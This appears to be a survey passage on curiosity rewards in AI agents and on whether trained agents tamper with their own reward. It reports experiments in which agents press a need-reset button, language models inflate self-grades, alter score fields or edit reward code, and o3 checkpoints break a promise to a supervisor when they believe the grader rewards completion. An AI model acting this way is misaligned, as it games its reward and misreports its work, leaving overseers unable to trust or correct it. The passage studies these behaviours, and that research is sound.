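A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as running code or searching the web, and read the results. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue that most such agents explore by sampling rather than out of curiosity. The model's weights stay fixed during a task. Engineers can make its outputs more varied or let it search more alternatives, but it does not choose actions in order to learn about the environment. One of the co-authors, Jürgen Schmidhuber, proposed the first curiosity rewards in the early 1990s.

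Some training methods use a bonus that their designers call curiosity. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE) rewards a model for answers with high perplexity, which means the model assigned low probabilities to its own words. Perplexity is 2 if the model gave every word a probability of 1/2, and 4 if it gave every word a probability of 1/4. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such bonuses can be useful, because varied answers help training escape poor solutions, but they object that the bonus measures the model's own output rather than the environment's response.

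Orseau's argument about faked knowledge supports this objection, because a perplexity bonus rewards a model for messages it wrote itself. The model can raise its score by picking less likely words, without running any experiments.

Amayuelas and colleagues describe three systems that come closer to curiosity about the world:

- **WorldLLM** keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them in the light of what happens, and chooses actions that test them.
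- **SENSEI** trains a separate model of the world and explores where that model is uncertain.
- **AutoDiscovery** asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to decide what to investigate next.

AutoDiscovery is the most like KL-KSA because it rewards a change in belief. But the belief is whatever the language model reports, and these reports need not follow Bayes' rule. WorldLLM shows the risk of taking practical advice directly from the theory. It tested both prediction error and learning progress, and prediction error worked better because progress was hard to estimate.

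A language model can also learn during a task from its context, the limited stretch of recent text that it can read at once. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may amount to improving a model of the environment. But the improvement disappears once the text drops out of the context, so an agent may investigate the same thing twice. They cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained a policy to maximize what a fixed language model learned from its context. The method worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment.

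They propose tests that don't require looking inside the model. One checks whether an agent chooses the more informative of two equally useful actions, and whether that preference disappears when researchers switch off the curiosity signal. Another clears the agent's context and checks whether its predictions remain accurate using its stored notes. They say that until a system has taken such tests, one should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated its curiosity.

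### Which premises survive training

KL-KSA's guarantees depend on exact Bayesian beliefs, planning, an intact history and a utility function that nothing in the environment can change. A trained network only partly meets these conditions.

The ensemble's beliefs are the least like KL-KSA's. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose movement is not random but is extremely hard to predict. If the networks in the ensemble are too simple for the task, they may all settle on the same poor prediction, and the bonus then disappears. KL-KSA has a hypothesis that describes the keys correctly, so it would see that there was more to learn. Bhaskara and Wang regard giving up on such things as a sensible use of a limited network. But a bonus of zero means only that these networks have stopped improving, and there may still be more to discover.

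Planning is also much weaker than in KL-KSA. Many systems do not plan at all and only make actions more likely if they earned a bonus in the past. The agents of Joseph and colleagues look ahead about 15 imagined steps, in a world model that may be wrong. KL-KSA avoids a trap it knows about because it can foresee everything the trap would stop it from learning.

Curious game-playing agents often avoid dying, but for a different reason. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so death just returned the agent to the beginning. The agent avoided dying because the beginning was boring. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues found that agents explored more rooms under this arrangement, and suggested that an agent whose future ends with the game may be too cautious. The arrangement suits a simulator, which can always restart. It would prepare an agent poorly for a world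 where some mistakes are permanent, because it removes KL-KSA's main reason for caution.

Many systems keep an accurate record of past observations that the game cannot alter, just as AIXI's environment cannot alter its history. But the curiosity bonus depends on the network's weights, which can lose information that the record still contains.

All of these noise experiments meet the last condition best, because a training program outside the game computes the bonus and no action in the game can edit that program. The agent is as separate from its world as AIXI is, and tests that let agents alter their reward have to remove this protection. The separation is still incomplete, because the network that computes the bonus trains on whatever the agent chooses to look at, so the agent's behaviour changes the standard used to judge it.

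The difference between surprise and information gain does carry over. In the experiments with trained networks, as in the theory, noise mostly harmed agents rewarded for surprise more than those rewarded for information gain, so designers can use the theory to choose which quantity to aim for.

KL-KSA's information gain from noise is exactly zero because it calculates the gain from its true beliefs. A trained network has to learn its estimate of the gain from the same noisy data, with no guarantee that the estimate will be correct. One-step learning progress is meant to measure the same quantity as KL-KSA, but on Bhaskara and Wang's grid, a network that explored using it learned less than one that explored at random.

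## Do trained agents take control of their own reward?

In the curiosity experiments, a program outside the game computed the bonus, and no action in the game could change it. Other researchers have deliberately removed this protection by giving an agent some way to set its own reward, then training it to see what it does.

Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent will use any means of controlling its own reward once it is confident enough that the means exists. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, expect much the same of advanced agents in general. But both arguments are about agents that can foresee the results of tampering. Most trained agents simply try actions, and training makes the ones that brought reward more common.

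### A reward with a reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward modelled on drives such as hunger. In a small grid world called DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Meeting a need lowers it, and the agent gets a reward equal to the fall in its total drive, $D$:

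$$D(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}h_k^2,\qquad r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1})$$

When these rewards are added up over an episode, all but the first and last terms cancel, so the agent cannot earn more from them than its starting drive of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Reaching the goal brings a separate reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes.

Metoyer then added a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start immediately earns the whole 0.75, which is the most an agent can get without reaching the goal. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could get at least 1.46, after discounting, by pressing the button once or twice and also solving the task. The button therefore gives an agent less reason to neglect the task than Ring and Orseau's delusion box does, since the box can give the maximum reward at every step.

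The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably solved DoorKey, compared with only 2 of 80 with the button. In a second task, KeyCorridor, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none did with it.

The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they did not become expert tamperers either. An agent choosing at random would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. The DoorKey agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when they grew faster. They usually picked up the key, but opened the door in at most 17 per cent of episodes. Their total return was about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned, so they did badly even on the reward they were trained on.

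Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. Because a random agent presses the button so often, its needs stay low and it collects most of the 0.75 without learning anything. The goal reward is rare, and the frequent small rewards from pressing may obscure it. The training logs are consistent with this explanation. Half of the agents had reached the goal by chance within about 27,000 of their two million training steps, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it. The button therefore mostly prevented agents from learning the task, rather than drawing them away from it after they had learned it.

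Charging for the button restored the task. The table covers DoorKey with slowly growing needs.

| Price of one press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops using the button when the penalty for pressing it rises above about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, the best policy presses the button once at the start and then solves the task, but the trained agents kept pressing it and mostly failed. Metoyer had predicted that at a penalty of 0.1 the agents would still press too much and only 3 of 20 runs would succeed, but all 20 succeeded.

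Under the same training settings, all 20 runs succeeded when the agent had a reward for meeting needs that it could not reset, compared with 11 of 20 with only the goal reward. When the agent could reset the extra reward with a free button, only 1 of 20 runs succeeded, which was worse than having no extra reward. These results come from one algorithm on two small tasks. Metoyer did not vary how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that stayed nearly random.

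### Models that mark their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models more direct control over the reward by letting them choose it. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews and write one-sentence summaries of news articles.

In the control condition, the reward was an outside measure of the answer's quality. In the "honest" condition, the model also gave itself a grade between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "self-grade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them shows the effect of the model controlling its reward, rather than the effect of grading itself.

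When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. Under outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. Its self-grades exceeded its accuracy by an average of 0.92 when they determined its reward and 0.55 when they did not. The model was therefore overconfident even without control of its reward, and that control added about 0.37 to the gap. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, self-grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20.

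Africa and Ting also prove a version of the delusion-box argument. Suppose tampering always earns a reward of 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step on average. If both are always available, then

$$Q^*(s,\text{tamper})-Q^*(s,\text{work})\ge 1-r_{\text{task}}$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of taking an action in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If honest work earns at most 0.6, each step of it costs the agent at least 0.4. Ring and Orseau's agent has to become confident that the box exists, but this result describes an agent that already knows its best policy. It does not establish that training will find that policy.

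Training in the experiment needed little exploration to make higher grades more common, because the model wrote a grade every time and higher grades brought more reward. The reward did not depend on the answer, so training did not favour good summaries over bad ones. The low accuracy shows this lack of useful feedback, not a deliberate choice of tampering over honest work. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, because Mistral still got 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do some arithmetic and training did not destroy that ability.

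*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) gave language models a wider choice of loopholes in four games. Models often learned to overclaim that their answers were correct, to copy text that an automatic measure would score highly, or to alter a score field they could access. Sometimes their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so monitoring performance alone would have missed the problem. The tricks carried over to other tasks to a limited extent. Models could also learn them by imitating a model that used them, but in several cases the tricks lasted longer in models that had learned them through reward.

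### Is reward a goal or a source of habits?

Researchers disagree about what training on reward produces. Some expect a capable agent to pursue reward itself and to get it by any route it discovers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues that people can easily see how an agent could get more reward by changing the program that computes it, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced learning system could not see this too.

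Alex Turner rejected this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward during training strengthens whatever the agent was computing just before it received the reward. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish becomes better at recognising rubbish and more inclined to pick it up, but this does not make it value the number in its reward register. If the robot never touched the register during training, it has no habit of touching it, even if doing so would produce an enormous reward. Turner concluded that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake.

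*Physics of RL* makes the related point that a model can learn to take highly rewarded actions without representing reward. In the extreme case, it memorizes a good action for every training situation.

The main objection concerns planning. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's account fits methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. But some systems, of which AIXI is the purest example, learn to predict reward and then search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. If such a system correctly predicts that editing the register will bring more reward, it will edit the register even if it has never done so before.

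Turner has since accepted that his account also needs adjusting for language models. The robot starts training with no information about reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward, graders and AI systems that cheat. If it reasons about what a grader will reward and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning, as it can any other reasoning that leads to a high score.

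Much of what people call reward hacking is compatible with both views. A model that makes a failing test pass by skipping it may be pursuing reward, or it may have a habit of skipping difficult tests. In the self-grading experiment, the models wrote high grades after training had rewarded the ones they wrote earlier, as Turner's account predicts, but an agent pursuing reward would have done the same.

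An agent can appear to behave safely because it has misunderstood the test. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of older safety tests. In one test, the agent should not try to avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked straight into the tile and got an excellent score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

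### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experimenter can test the two views by changing what a model believes will bring reward while keeping its task the same. The model's behaviour should follow the new belief if it pursues reward, but change little if it merely has habits suited to the task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at several stages, or checkpoints, of a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but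 its task turned out to be impossible without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended mostly on whether it thought the grader wanted honesty. The researchers ran the same kind of test on harmless choices of coding style, such as which of two ways to write a loop. The models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers as training went on. When the grader was not involved, their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

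In the companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) checked the method by training models to please one particular authority. The test correctly identified that authority on a set of short programming tasks. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. That training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

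*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found a similar trend in a simpler setting. The model received a direct instruction along with a hint that a different answer would be rewarded. Later checkpoints followed the hint more often. They did not follow it when it was labeled as something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss", so they were not just copying unusual text in the prompt. Warnings that people would review the model's reasoning did not completely stop the late checkpoint from following the hint, and its reasoning sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

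These experiments are the best for separating the two views, and they count against the claim that training produces only habits tied to particular tasks. They are harder to reconcile with Turner's conclusion than with his account of how training works. A model that scores well whenever it considers what the grader will reward may acquire a habit of doing so, and if that habit is general enough, it is hard to distinguish from a goal. The difference grew from 16 to 78 points during training, which fits this explanation.

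These results do not show that the models would use a delusion box, for two reasons. The models followed what they believed the grader preferred, but they had no means of replacing the grader or setting its score. Højmark and colleagues also do not claim to know whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model that wants approval for its own sake would have a reason to use a delusion box, but one with a further aim might have no use for a false reward that left that aim unfulfilled.

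A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, which Metoyer cites, comes closer to actual tampering. They trained language models in environments with easier loopholes, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. Some models tampered with this code without having practised doing so, but only in a tiny fraction of trials. Learning to exploit easier loopholes can therefore lead models to tamper with their reward, but far less reliably than an ideal reward-seeker would.

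### What exploration explains, and what planning explains

The delusion-box argument assumes that the agent has learned about the box. Trained agents might tamper less than the theory predicts if they never discover that they can. In these experiments, tampering was easy to discover because the button was one of seven actions and gave reward on the first press, and agents could pick a higher number every time they graded themselves. Instead, the agents failed to explore the task.

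Çağatan and Zhao also blame exploration for what happened when they trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on some of the safety tests. They think that a language model is competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and then never tries anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. But in two of their tests, exploration cannot be the whole explanation:

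- In Absent Supervisor, a forbidden shortcut costs nothing when nobody is watching. The shortcut earns more of the reward the agent receives, so an agent that had explored everything would still take it.
- In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. The trained models earned about 22 this way. A different model that completed laps earned about 24, so better exploration would have gained them very little.

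A third test, Island Navigation, is a clearer case of poor exploration. The smaller models walked into the water and ended the episode early, because this lost less reward than wandering around without finding the goal. Reaching the goal earned far more, and one run of the largest model learned to reach it.

Tomato Watering, in which a bucket makes every tomato look watered, is the closest of these tests to a delusion box. Çağatan and Zhao did not train models on it, but only tested existing ones with prompts that left out the goal and the reward. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on what it observed and 3.4 on tomatoes it had actually watered, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. GPT-5-mini's scores show that it spent time at the bucket, but not that it went there to fool itself.

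Planning accounts for more of the difference between trained and ideal agents. Majha and colleagues' simulated agents tampered consistently if they planned far enough ahead. An ideal planner in DoorKey would also use the button, but it would calculate that a second or third press adds almost nothing and go on to the goal. The PPO agents responded to how often each action had been rewarded, without making this comparison, and pressing the button was rewarded constantly.

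The same weakness appeared in DoorKey without the button. When needs grew quickly, many agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, which relieved one need while the other two stayed high. At the fastest growth rate, these agents had an average return of −0.94, and none of them beat the best way of solving the task on any of the 200 layouts. In KeyCorridor, agents started doing this early in training, but almost all stopped once they had learned the task.

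The ideal-agent argument therefore correctly predicts that trained agents will exploit a reward they can easily set, and that a large enough penalty will stop them. It does not predict how much their task performance will suffer. Metoyer's limit of 0.75 removed the ideal agent's reason for abandoning the task, but the trained agents still failed at the task. Removing a perfect planner's incentive to tamper does not necessarily protect a learner that plans badly.

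The argument's most worrying prediction is that an agent will tamper the first time it gets the chance, because it understands what tampering will do. The experiments with the button and the self-grades didn't test this, since training rewarded the tampering as it occurred. The o3 checkpoints had much of the required understanding but no opportunity to tamper. A proper test of the delusion box would need a planner with both.

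### A curiosity bonus with a reset button

One of the three needs in DoorKey is a simple form of curiosity, because the agent meets it by seeing views that are new in that episode. The button satisfied this need along with the others, so the experiment is partly about tampering with a curiosity reward. But a curious agent would gain more from a button that made old things new again than from one that satisfied its curiosity.

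Metoyer lists such a case as untested, a novelty reward that depends on a memory the agent can reset. Under the count-based bonus that Hwang and colleagues used, $1/\sqrt{N}$, an agent that stares at one view for 100 steps earns about 18.6. If it erases the count at every other step and looks again in between, it earns 50, assuming that erasing earns nothing. If it sees a new view at every step, it earns 100. This suggests that an ideal agent would explore while it could find new things quickly, and start erasing when they became scarce.

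Even without tampering, some curiosity rewards lead a perfect planner to choose random noise over knowledge. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then switches off a colourful display. The other keeps the display on but gives no information about the alarm. The agent already knows the probabilities of the display's random colours, so they provide one bit of surprise every second step but no knowledge. Viteri and colleagues prove that the best policies for the surprise rewards of Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA always choose the display, however patient the agent is.

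Here the reward is at fault, whereas in DoorKey the reward favoured solving the task and the learner failed. A curiosity bonus with an erasable memory could have both problems. An ideal agent would wait to erase its memory until few new views were left, but a trained one might erase it sooner. Early in training, an agent that moves almost at random sees the same few views repeatedly, so erasing the memory would increase its reward well before it had learned to explore.
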